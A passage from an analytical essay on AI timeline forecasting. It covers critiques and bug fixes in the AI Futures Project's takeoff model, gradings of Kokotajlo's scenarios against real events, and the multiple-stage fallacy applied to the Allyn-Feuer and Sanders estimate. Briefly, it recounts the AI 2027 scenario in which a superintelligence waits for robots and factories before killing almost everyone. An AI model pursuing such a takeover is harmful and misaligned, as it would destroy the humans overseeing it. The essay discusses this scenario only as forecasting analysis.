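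titotal also argued that the model was too complicated for the handful of data points behind it. As an illustration, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three parameters. They matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other a horizon of a few months. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique. The example doesn't favour small models, though, because three parameters were already enough to produce wildly different futures.

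In favor of a larger model, the team argued that forecasters who leave out an important factor usually adjust for it by intuition anyway, and that readers can inspect a number in a model more easily than a hunch. titotal declined to offer an alternative forecast and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that people can't avoid relying on some view of the date. Someone who spends years and a lot of money on law school, for example, is betting that AI won't soon make the degree worthless.

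titotal's most useful discovery was a bug. The model used a multiplier for how much AI speeds up research, starting at about 1.1 and reaching 8.5 with the superhuman coder. Halfway there, the code gave 3.06, the geometric mean of those two numbers. Lifland had meant to average only the part above 1, which gives √(0.1 × 7.5) + 1 ≈ 1.87. titotal found the problem by running the model backwards. For past years it gave multipliers below 1, as if AI had once slowed researchers down.

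Fixing the bug delayed the median date for the superhuman coder by nine months. This and other corrections, some prompted by a second critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the estimated chance of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. A forecast based purely on intuition could contain an equally large error, but there would be no code that critics could run to find it.

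### Where the five years came from

With Lifland's median parameters and accelerating time horizons, the original model put the superhuman coder in January 2027. The AI Futures Model moved the date again, to December 2031. The AI Futures Project gives a rough breakdown of this five-year shift.

| Cause | Added delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
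| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

The first row includes an assumption the team hadn't realised it was making, which is that software improvements never get harder to find. As a result, in the old model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever. The rest of the two years comes from lower estimates of how much AI helps along the way, and the bug accounts for about half of that reduction.

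Kwa's first equation shows how much the hidden assumption matters. Suppose research output is growing just fast enough to keep software improving fivefold a year, and β is 0.5. AI then permanently doubles research output. Software improves faster at first, but further improvements are harder to find, and the growth rate gradually returns to its original level. The software ends up four times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, equal to about ten months of progress. Under the hidden assumption, the same doubling would have halved the remaining wait, however long it was.

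Writing such an equation requires choosing a value for β, so an explicit account of software progress makes that assumption visible. The row about experiments is similar, because the old model treated research as labour alone and so left out a possible bottleneck.

Only about 0.6 years of the five-year shift came from time horizons growing more slowly than the team had expected. Most of the rest came from better modelling. The forecasters' own estimates moved less than the model's because they had never fully trusted the model. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035, according to the AI Futures Project.

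By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project gives faster growth in METR's measurements as one cause. Another was that Kokotajlo, impressed by Anthropic's Opus 4.6, cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

The mid-2026 update brought the dates slightly earlier again, but it also added a step to takeoff. Until then, the simulated companies had benefited from each software improvement immediately. Real companies have to train a new AI first, and including that delay made very fast takeoffs less likely. A third forecaster on the team suspected that other such steps were still missing, and gave a 25% chance that unknown bottlenecks would make takeoff last at least six months.

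Adding detail doesn't always lead to later dates. The model still leaves out AI's help with making chips, which would shorten the slowest takeoffs.

### When simple and complex models agree

Kwa concluded that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. His model has no time horizons, no separate research taste and no point at which AI does everything, but it still predicts near-complete automation in the early 2030s. The larger model's automation date therefore probably doesn't depend on those features, and its 33 parameters alone aren't a reason to dismiss that date.

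The two models' agreement is not evidence for the assumptions they share. Both use the same kind of automation curve and software progress equation. Kwa's forecast of computing power after 2030 approximates the AI Futures team's, and he based his parameter ranges on educated guesses from other models and from people he asked. Errors in those guesses can bias both models in the same direction.

This had already happened with the models behind *AI 2027*. The team had built a simple model that extended the time-horizon trend and a more elaborate one that added a series of gaps between passing a benchmark and doing real work. With Lifland's parameters, the simple model gave August 2027 and the elaborate one December 2028. Partly because of these results, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2032 to 2031. But both models used the same flawed calculation of how much AI would speed up research.

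Methods with different inputs provide a better check. Epoch AI's GATE model bases its estimate of the computing power needed for AGI on the human brain instead of coding tests, and its median parameters give a date of 2034. The AI Futures Project also extrapolated revenue. If the leading AI companies had revenue of $20 billion a year at the end of 2025 and it kept growing 4.1-fold a year, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. These methods share fewer assumptions with Kwa's and give similar dates, but they still extend recent growth, which could stop.

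Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. The AI Futures team now makes its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so the forecasts leave out the chance of a deliberate slowdown.

A wall could be a missing discovery. One reader of the AI Futures Project's reply to titotal thought it more likely than not that superintelligence needs at least one more breakthrough, which could take a very long time. Automated research might need one too. Suppose several models all give a 60% chance of automated research by 2032, but there is a 50% chance that it needs a discovery they leave out, and only a 30% chance that the discovery comes in time. If the discovery's timing is independent of everything else, the probability falls to 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.39, even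 though every model gives 60%.

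## How detailed AI scenarios have fared

The takeoff models put automated research several years away, so nobody can check their dates yet. A detailed scenario is easier to test because its author also dates many smaller, earlier events. Two of Kokotajlo's scenarios are old enough to grade: *AI 2027* and *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

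### *What 2026 Looks Like*

The essay is an imagined history of each year from 2022 to 2026. The fullest outside evaluation, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), picks out 35 predictions for the first three years. The evaluator scored each prediction for correctness and rated its difficulty from 1 (something people already knew) to 5 (a prescient guess with no trend to go on).

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
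|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

More than half of the predictions were right, and every wrong one had a difficulty of at least 3. The share of wrong predictions rose from about a tenth in the first two years to nearly a third in 2024.

One of Kokotajlo's most impressive correct predictions was that by 2023 AI companies would earn enough to recoup their training costs within about a year. He also expected the largest training run of 2024 to use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, and Grok-2, a model from that year, used about 3 × 10²⁵. His less successful predictions were that excitement about chatbots would fade in 2024 and that new factories would end the chip shortage. Seven chip factories opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seem able to make chips useful for AI. The evaluator's impression was that Kokotajlo predicted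 technology better than its effects on society.

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the later years with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's biggest miss was to imagine that AI propaganda and censorship would split the internet until liberals and conservatives used entirely separate technology. He told Collier that he was probably wrong about this, although the influence of bots is hard to measure.

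Kokotajlo correctly forecast that AI agents that browse the web and work for long periods would arrive in 2025. He expected companies to build them by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used maths, coding and web research problems instead. Anyone who had treated the games as a necessary step would have underestimated the probability that the agents would arrive.

The grades are rough. The evaluator spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after talking to Lifland, who was already working with Kokotajlo. Graders also disagree. The evaluation lists "no substantially bigger models in 2024" among the most impressive predictions, but Collier counts it as partly wrong because companies did train some bigger models.

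The result of 19 out of 35 is also hard to judge without a comparison. The evaluation reports an average correctness of 1.43 out of 2 (the counts in the table give 1.34), compared with 0.82 for the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. But Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average. A fairer comparison would be with other people's forecasts from 2021, which the evaluation doesn't include.

Luck may explain part of the success of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, says a reader who missed the date could take it for a garbled but basically reasonable history. People remember the essay because it turned out to be fairly accurate. If a thousand people had written such essays in 2021, the best would look prescient even if everyone had been guessing. Probably far fewer tried, so this selection effect can't easily explain the whole record, but Kokotajlo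 says he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

### How the authors grade *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) introduced the team's method, which compares the pace of real progress on each quantity with the pace in the scenario. If a company in the scenario reaches some level of revenue in six months and a real company takes eight, the pace is 75%. In February 2026 the average across quantities was about 65%, and most of the predictions without numbers were on pace.

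The table includes some results from the team's second grading, in mid-2026.

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| A company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that much in October |
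| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | The lead was 0 to 2 months |
| Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | They were about seven months behind |
| The leading company can keep out insiders and cybercrime gangs by mid-2026 | The authors doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI can |

The average pace depends on how the forecasters weight the predictions. Seven of the 15 predictions in the first grading were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecasters averaged by category instead, which lowered their grade.

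In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to roughly 70% to 90%. The team called the story's early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", "very on-point". The next section, "China Wakes Up", in which Beijing starts to nationalise AI research, was less accurate. The forecasters say they are not China experts, but they think they would have heard about anything on that scale.

The two averages are not directly comparable, because the team changed what it measured. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because they were old. It also skipped the largest Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data. It split its estimate of how much AI speeds up research into separate figures for public models and models that companies use internally. Dropping old predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but a record of accuracy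 should include them. The changes did not obviously favour the authors, since they removed the SWE-bench prediction, one of the worst misses, along with several predictions that had gone well.

The largest error in the second grading concerned public attention to AI. The survey the team used showed no increase, but the forecasters wonder whether they chose the wrong measure, since AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but the point of choosing a measure in advance is to stop forecasters from overruling it later with their impressions.

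Kokotajlo also used the grade to make new forecasts. If events continue at 75% of the story's pace, the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028. He gave this method little weight, and it moved his forecast only one month earlier. The method assumes that later stages will slip by the same proportion as earlier ones, but the team already expects computing power and staff to grow more slowly. In February, allowing for that slowdown moved the projected takeoff from late 2027–mid-2029 to mid-2028–mid-2030.

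### A dispute over one number

In the first grading, AI's speedup of software research had progressed at only 17% of the predicted pace. A 2026 review on the blog Second Thoughts argued that this speedup was the most important part of the forecast, and that the 65% average mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and datacentre construction.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that most of the shortfall came from a mistaken starting point. When they wrote *AI 2027*, METR had not yet published its study finding that AI tools slowed programmers down. They later lowered their estimate of the speedup in early 2025, and their estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of the year. They thought the speedup was growing about as fast as they had expected, but from a lower level.

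The two readings lead to very different forecasts. If the real curve is about eight months behind the story's, the superhuman coder moves from March to November 2027. If progress runs at 17% of the predicted pace, the 23 months from the story's start to its superhuman coder become 135, and the milestone moves to 2036. The later evidence on coding uplift fits the first reading better. But the original estimate was still wrong, and the authors were comparing two educated guesses, because nobody can observe the speedup directly.

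### Outside graders

Independent gradings are valuable because the scenario's authors have an interest in the result, but the ones so far are no stricter than the authors' own. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded that reality was about a month behind the scenario, and that everything due in August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. The scenario authors' figures contradict this, since the best SWE-bench score was still only 81% at the end of the year.

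A more systematic attempt, *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026), follows 53 predictions. Its creator, who is based in Hamburg and has no connection to AI 2027's authors, uses AI agents to gather evidence and personally approves every status change. After a year, 14 predictions were confirmed, 3 were ahead of schedule, 10 were on track, 4 were behind, 13 were "emerging" and 9 were not yet testable.

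The first three groups make up 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%. Leaving out the untestable ones raises the share to 61%, and leaving out the "emerging" ones too raises it to 87%. The tracker has no category for a prediction that has failed, so the prediction that China would nationalise AI research, for example, could stay marked "behind" forever.

According to the tracker, predictions about security risks and government involvement tended to come true early, while predictions about capabilities tended to run late. Its main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown security flaws by itself in spring 2026. The tracker matches the model to Agent-2, which appears in the story in January 2027, and so counts it as about a year early.

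But FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) matches Mythos to a passage about Agent-1, whose training in coding also makes it a good hacker. That passage is set in late 2025, which would put Mythos a few months behind the scenario. Whether risks are arriving before capabilities therefore depends partly on which passage a grader compares with the news.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, is only partly an outsider, because it contributed to the original timelines forecast, though it was more conservative than the authors. In its update, it finds an "unnerving number of parallels" between the story and real events, but some of them are loose. In the story, OpenBrain sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch compares this to the US government's attempt in February 2026 to cut Anthropic off from federal contracts as a "supply chain risk", which a judge blocked. Both involve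 politics and AI safety, but few readers would have predicted the second event from the first. FutureSearch concedes that it can't measure how many details were right, and it moved its own forecast for the superhuman coder by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

### Objections to telling a single story

Marcus objects that *AI 2027* doesn't analyse alternative scenarios or give their probabilities. He likens it to the Linda problem and would have preferred something like a decision tree with a probability on each branch.

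This is only partly fair. The scenario has two endings, and Lifland told AXRP that the team added the second partly to avoid seeming more confident than it was. A supplement also gives probabilities for when the superhuman coder will arrive, and Marcus himself cites them to show that it might arrive after 2050. But the scenario gives no probabilities for its political events, which makes it harder to grade. If the team had given China's nationalisation of AI research a 30% chance, its absence would barely count against them, but a 95% chance would have been a serious error.

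Marcus also thought there was only a small chance of reliable agents that truly advance AI research by the end of 2025, and that systems like Agent-1 would probably remain demos for years. He was close on the first prediction, because at the end of 2025 AI helped a great deal with coding but much less with the rest of research. He was wrong on the second, because Anthropic's coding agent was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025.

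Harms called the story unrealistically smooth in his MIRI essay. He blames the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take by imagining that every step goes to plan. He predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast, and its authors have reached the same conclusion each time they have graded it so far. He also doubted that one company would get three months ahead of the others, or that China would suddenly "wake up" in mid-2026, since societies usually change their minds gradually. Both doubts look right. Lifland conceded on AXRP that the team should perhaps have included more strange events, although critics would then have had more to call absurd.

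### Why write the details down?

Kokotajlo and colleagues give two main reasons for writing a detailed scenario. Concrete predictions let people check years later who was right, and writing out the whole story helps the writers notice questions they would otherwise miss. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a possible future, and on comments from more than 100 readers. They wrote the story one period at a time, then discarded it and started again.

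The slowdown ending is the best example of a gap this process exposed. The team first tried to write a version in which humanity survives even if making AI safe takes much longer than a few months. According to Lifland, they couldn't find plausible political events that would allow such a long pause. In the published version, a short pause happens to be enough. Someone who had only written "governments slow down and solve the problem" might never have noticed the difficulty.

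Readers can also find gaps in a detailed scenario. AXRP's host asked why the story's superintelligence, which exists by the end of 2027, waits until 2030 to kill almost everyone. Lifland suggested that it waits until it has enough robots and factories to survive without people, but admitted the team had not thought much about the exact timing.

Kokotajlo told Collier that stories complement ordinary forecasts, which give a probability for one well-defined event. People who argue about "fast" and "slow" takeoff may mean different things without realising it, and comparing two stories can make their disagreement clear. An author may also come to find a story less plausible after discovering a gap in the plot that no revision fixes. This is a useful check on a vivid idea, but writers can usually invent something to fill a gap, and the experiments on judgment suggest that they may then believe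 the story too readily.

The authors offered thousands of dollars in prizes for alternative scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed with the response. One reply that gave its own dates, *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), predicts that AI still won't substantially speed up software projects in 2027. In mid-2026, Kokotajlo estimated that AI had already doubled the speed of programmers at the leading companies. This direct disagreement is much easier to settle than a general argument about whether AI is overhyped.

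### Several stories, or a plan

Some writers use detailed scenarios for purposes other than prediction. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wants policymakers to test their ideas against very different futures. CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, which differ in whether automated research leads to rapid progress and whether one dominant player or many competitors control advanced AI. Each scenario lists its assumptions and has two endings.

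In the "Plateau" scenario, for instance, AI companies run short of good training data and investors lose interest. A leading company then gambles on one enormous training run. In one ending the run disappoints, and cheap, openly available models spread benefits widely. In the other the run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and within weeks hackers are using versions without safeguards. A policy on open models has to work in both endings, even if neither is likely to happen exactly as described.

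This meets Marcus's demand for alternatives but not for probabilities. Five stories can cover more possibilities than one, but they are still a tiny sample, and it would be a mistake to treat each as having a one-in-five chance. Events can also rule some of them out. In "Plateau", progress stalls and investment dries up by late 2026, but in mid-2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year.

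The AI Futures Project has moved from prediction to advice. Its *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, describes what the authors think should happen. In this scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the American and Chinese governments make a deal to delay it until 2040. If the two governments never make such a deal, the authors will not have predicted wrongly.

Details help readers judge whether a plan is possible. One reader objected that the story seems to assume political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028, and asked why the American government would leave such powerful companies in private hands. A shorter recommendation to "negotiate with China" would not have raised either issue.

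### What a partly correct scenario is evidence for

A scenario can fail as an exact story and still support the view of AI behind it. Suppose one view gives each of ten predictions a 0.7 chance, a rival view gives each a 0.4 chance, and the predictions are independent under both views. Even the first view gives the full story only a 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03 chance. If seven of the ten come true, the result is

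(0.7 / 0.4)⁷ × (0.3 / 0.6)³ ≈ 6.3

times as likely under the first view as under the second. A reader who began with no preference should now favour the first view by about six to one. Real predictions are often linked, since rising revenue and better coding agents go together, so seven real hits are worth less than this.

Correct predictions are almost no evidence for a scenario if the rival view predicted them too. If each prediction had a 0.65 chance under the rival view, the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.06. The early part of *AI 2027* is close to this case, at least when the rival is the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly like other technologies. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two teams agree that AI could outscore the best humans on all the main benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that strong AGI will probably not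 arrive before 2029. High benchmark scores therefore do little to show which team is right, though they are stronger evidence against people who expected AI to stall.

The early successes are also weak evidence about the later stages, which depend on AI-driven research changing the trends that the early chapters extend. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'*, a reader's critique, describes most scenes as sober extrapolations of the scene before, with science-fiction technology added in three or four places. Its author finds it plausible that human researchers will become useless, but decades later than the scenario has it, and someone with this view could have predicted every success so far.

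Kokotajlo accepts part of this argument. He told Collier that his 2021 essay had to anticipate the steps from programs that predict text to chatbots, then to models that reason in writing, and then to agents. *AI 2027* covers a shorter period but more technological changes, including AIs that never stop learning, entirely new designs and the runaway acceleration of research. He thinks this probably makes the period harder to predict. His success with the earlier steps is a reason to take his judgment about the later ones seriously, but it is evidence about his skill as a forecaster more than about whether research will accelerate.

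A direct test would have to measure that acceleration. In the story, AI's boost to algorithmic progress grows from 1.5× to 4× in about a year. If a real company automated nearly all of its coding but its research sped up only a little, that would be strong evidence against the later chapters, long before anyone could build superintelligence. In the discussion on Second Thoughts, Lifland said he expects plenty of evidence of this kind before strong AGI arrives, but he worries that it will be too ambiguous to change many people's minds.

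## Forecasts made by multiplying stages

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a story and left many of its events without probabilities. Some forecasters instead list the stages an outcome has to pass through, give each stage a probability and multiply the probabilities. The best-known case of this method failing comes from American politics.

### Six stages of doom

In the summer of 2015, Donald Trump led the polls for the Republican presidential nomination. Nate Silver, the statistician behind the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave him about a 2% chance of winning it. Silver listed six "stages of doom" and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which makes his chance of surviving all six 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* describes two of the stages: "heightened scrutiny", when voters start to weigh a candidate's strengths and weaknesses,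 and the "endgame", when party leaders might do everything they could to stop him.

Trump won the nomination. In May 2016 Silver published a long account of his error, which Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* summarises. He thought most of the problem may have been that his early forecasts were educated guesses, not the output of a statistical model. *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports that he didn't build a model because the current nomination system dates only from 1972 and the data on it are patchy. Silver also thought he had overlearned a lesson from four years earlier, when he criticised experts for writing off another outsider, Herman Cain, who dropped out a month later.

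With hindsight, Silver suggested that 10% to 12% would have been a better starting estimate. Readers of the blog of Sam Wang, who analyses election polls at Princeton, traced this range to six to eight earlier candidates whom Silver considered comparable, all of whom had lost. A standard correction for small samples adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss, which gives a chance between 1/10 and 1/8. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016), Wang distrusted the revision and doubted that Silver would have made it if Trump had lost. In an earlier post, *Did data journalism lose* (2016), Wang blamed motivated reasoning, saying that FiveThirtyEight's writers disliked Trump and were slow to revise their view while the polls kept favouring him.

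Unlike these explanations, *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) addresses the multiplication itself. It points out that every candidate has to hold the public's attention, survive scrutiny, win early states and collect delegates. If all 17 candidates had a 1/64 chance, their chances would add up to only 27%, although one of them was almost certain to win. The argument shows that 50% is a bad default for each stage, but it doesn't prove that 2% was wrong for Trump, because Silver could have answered that the favourites deserved better odds at each stage.

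Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam think the real problem is that the stages are dependent, since a candidate who survives one is more likely to survive the next. Scientific American notes that by the time Trump reached the endgame, party leaders had far less than a 50% chance of stopping him.

Trump's victory alone can't show whether the method is bad, because events with a 2% chance happen about one time in 50. The victory was six times as likely under a 12% forecast as under a 2% forecast, so it is evidence against the lower number. But Silver could have reached 12% by the same method if he had given each of the six stages a 70% chance. To judge the method, someone would have to collect many forecasts made this way and check whether events given a 2% chance happen about 2% of the time.

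### The charge and a defence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, made Silver's forecast the standard example of the multiple-stage fallacy. This is the alleged error of making an outcome look improbable by splitting it into many stages and multiplying probability estimates that are too low. Critics have since accused Joseph Carlsmith of the same error in his estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe.

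The blogger Jeff Kaufman quotes Yudkowsky's argument at length in *multiple stage fallacy*. Yudkowsky suspected that when Silver judged Trump's chances of collecting delegates between March and June, he pictured Trump as he looked in 2015, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already won everything up to March. Knowing the rule about conditional probabilities doesn't prevent this mistake, because people change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they live through one.

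Yudkowsky also accused such forecasters of overlooking alternative routes to the same outcome, though he did not think this had mattered much in Silver's case. He added that because people tend to give middling probabilities, a motivated sceptic is tempted to list more stages.

Yudkowsky's other example, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was Kaufman's own estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained. For example, he thought it unlikely that running a revived mind on a computer would be too expensive, since a society able to do it at all would probably have very cheap computers. He knew of other routes to revival but gave the main alternative, repairing the body itself, less than a 0.1% chance.

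Kaufman had also wanted cryonics to work, and before doing the calculation he had chosen the probability at which he would sign up. He accepted one criticism of his first version, in which several catch-all categories added up to a 75% chance of failure for "other reasons".

Kaufman defends the method more generally as a protection against the planning fallacy, because a forecaster who has to put a number on each step must at least think about how that step could fail. He concedes that it is very hard to imagine a series of surprises and fully absorb them, so he takes these forecasts less seriously.

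Kaufman objects that Yudkowsky offered only two examples of the method's track record, and he asks readers for more. His own example is the conversion funnel, which businesses use to predict how many people will buy something. They estimate the share of people who get through each step, such as opening an advert or filling in a form, and multiply the shares. Kaufman thinks this works much better than guessing the overall rate, though he gives no figures.

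The comparison with funnels supports the method only where someone has measured the steps. If 1,000 people visit a shop's website, 100 put something in the basket and 40 of those pay, the 40% is automatically a conditional probability, because the shop counts only people who reached the basket. Forecasters have no such count for the step from AGI to cheap robots, because they cannot observe many civilisations that have invented AGI.

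### Ten factors for 2043

The most detailed AI forecast of this kind is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). They wrote it for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose judges put the probability between about 10% and 45%. Ari Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK. Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI, had a doctorate on new kinds of transistor and had done well in several forecasting competitions.

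They multiplied ten probabilities, each conditional on the ones above it.

| Factor | By 2043 | Running product | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 0.60 | 60% | 0.85 |
| A way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 0.40 | 24% | not needed |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 0.16 | 3.8% | 0.75 |
| Cheap, capable robots at scale | 0.60 | 2.3% | 0.90 |
| Mass production of chips and power | 0.46 | 1.1% | 0.99 |
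| No derailment by human regulation | 0.70 | 0.74% | 0.90 |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 0.90 | 0.67% | 0.95 |
| No derailment by war | 0.70 | 0.47% | 0.90 |
| No derailment by pandemics | 0.90 | 0.42% | 0.95 |
| No derailment by depression | 0.95 | 0.40% | 0.98 |

The paper defines transformative AGI much more strictly than people usually define transformative AI. By 2043, AI has to be doing nearly all valuable human work, at scale, for $25 an hour or less, including a share of the cost of training and a robot body where the job needs one. This excludes an AI that is as intelligent as a person but too expensive to run, as well as a cheap AI that can do only half of human work.

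Several factors follow from this definition. Robots are on the list because most jobs involve physical work and about 90% of workers earn less than $25 an hour, so an AI that did only office work for $25 an hour would replace few of them. Superintelligence doesn't require robots, a low hourly price, or enough chips to do a tenth of the world's work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers who think robots are unnecessary to set that factor to 100%.

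The factor for faster learning is necessary only because of the 2043 deadline. People need 20 to 30 years of practice to master skilled work, and they get much of it one attempt at a time. An AI chef that has to taste each soufflé before baking the next can't finish a hundred much sooner than a human chef. If AIs could learn only at this pace, an AGI invented in 2035 would not be a trained lawyer or chemist until long after 2043, but it would be ready well before 2100.

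The last five factors allow for the possibility that a setback occurs without derailing AGI. The estimated chance of derailment by war is 30%, which is a 40% chance of a severe war multiplied by a 75% chance that such a war delays AGI past the deadline.

### Are the later factors properly conditional?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders responded in their paper to the charge of the multiple-stage fallacy. They said they had allowed for alternative routes by keeping the steps generic and not assuming any particular algorithm or design. Their one firm assumption was that AGI would run on ordinary transistors, and they gave a replacement technology less than a 1% chance of arriving in time.

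They said that some of their conditional probabilities would be quite different without the condition. Conditioning raised some factors because they expected a world on course for AGI to build chip factories and power stations much faster than today. It lowered others because they also expected such a world to face more war and regulation, since rival governments would feel threatened and workers would fear for their jobs.

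They also estimated the same ten factors for 2100 and got 41%, so multiplying ten factors doesn't always give a tiny probability. But this doesn't test the 2043 figures, since the same two people chose both sets. Together the two results imply that if transformative AGI arrives by 2100, there is only about a 1% chance that it arrives by 2043, in the first 20 of the 77 years.

In a later online discussion, a critic asked why the cost factor was only 16% in a world that already had the algorithms for AGI. The critic argued that companies would surely use even an expensive AGI to improve software and chips, and that its running costs would fall quickly. Another reader replied that calling this a fallacy was unhelpful, because the paper plainly states that its probabilities are conditional. In that reader's view, the critic simply disagreed with the numbers and was guessing at how the forecasters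 reached them.

Readers can check whether a forecast's factors are consistent with each other, even though a low number alone doesn't show whether the forecaster forgot to condition each factor on the earlier stages. In Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's paper, the factor for chips and power is inconsistent with the one for cost. They considered seven levels of need, from under 100,000 silicon wafers to over a billion, gave them equal chances and averaged the odds of meeting each. But an AI workforce that needed 100 million wafers would already have failed the cost test. The paper assumes 50 chips per wafer and $2.50 an hour per chip, so this workforce would use 5 billion chips and cost about $110 trillion a year. It is supposed to do a trillion hours of work a year, so each hour would cost about $110.

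The fallacy is present here, but correcting it changes the final answer little. Dropping the three highest levels raises the factor from 0.46 to 0.79 and the final answer from 0.4% to 0.7%.

The critic's question about cost matters more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, which would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour on 2023 chips. Costs therefore had to fall about 100,000-fold. They expected better hardware to cut costs 10- to 100-fold, and the rest of the reduction had to come from an AGI that needs far less computation than the brain. They didn't know how much computation AGI would need, so they gave equal probability to ten possible amounts, each ten times the one before.

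The 16% is therefore sensitive to choices that are hard to defend precisely. Some combinations in their grid cost exactly $25 an hour, and counting those as successes would raise the cost factor to about 26%. Their figure for the brain is also high. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had estimated 10¹⁵ operations a second and used 10¹⁶ in several calculations. Dividing the whole spread by 10,000, which would bring it closer to her figures, would raise the cost factor to about 56%.

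An even spread also leaves out improvement over time. Kwa's model starts from a fivefold yearly gain in software efficiency, and at that rate a 10,000-fold improvement takes less than six years. That figure is for training AI, and running costs may not fall as fast, but a forecaster who assumes that the algorithms exist should allow for years of work on making them cheaper to run.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied to this kind of argument with historical examples. Steam engines helped miners dig the coal that powered steam engines, and engineers used computers to design better computers, but neither led to explosive growth. They also argued that research was limited by willingness to spend rather than by a shortage of clever people, since only a tiny fraction of the world's clever people worked on AI or chips. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will quickly build factories and power stations,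 but a weaker reason to doubt that it will make software cheaper to run, which needs no new factories.

### The factors in late 2026

Nobody can yet mark any of the ten factors as passed or failed, but there is now relevant evidence on the first three.

The evidence on algorithms is mixed. In 2023, the main complaint was that language models were unreliable. AI now writes most of the leading companies' code, so it has become reliable enough for a lot of paid work. But in November the best models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

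The 40% for faster learning looks too low for office work. AIs have learned to program, and to design experiments more efficiently than experts, without decades of practice. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had suggested that AIs might manage this by training in simulations, on huge collections of recorded work, or with many agents updating one shared model. It is still unclear whether the same methods will work for plumbing or nursing, and Epoch's board-game tests suggest that models still learn little from experience.

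In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day, or $300 an hour over an eight-hour day. That is far more than $25 an hour, though it may pay for several agents working at once, and a tiny fraction of $250,000 an hour. The computation needed for tasks that AI can already do therefore seems to be near the low end of the paper's range. Tasks it can't do yet may need much more.

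Success at coding is not evidence about robots. The need for chips and power stations will remain unknown until someone builds an AI that meets the definition. It is too early to judge the derailments. If the danger of war were constant and no war had interfered by the end of 2026, the war factor would rise only from 0.70 to about 0.75, because most of the period is still to come.

According to the paper, readers who expect AGI within five or ten years should substantially lower the probabilities they assign to derailment, because there is less time for anything to go wrong. Kokotajlo, who expects the Automated Coder in 2028, would have reason to do so.

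### What drives the result

The next table changes a few factors and leaves the others as they were.

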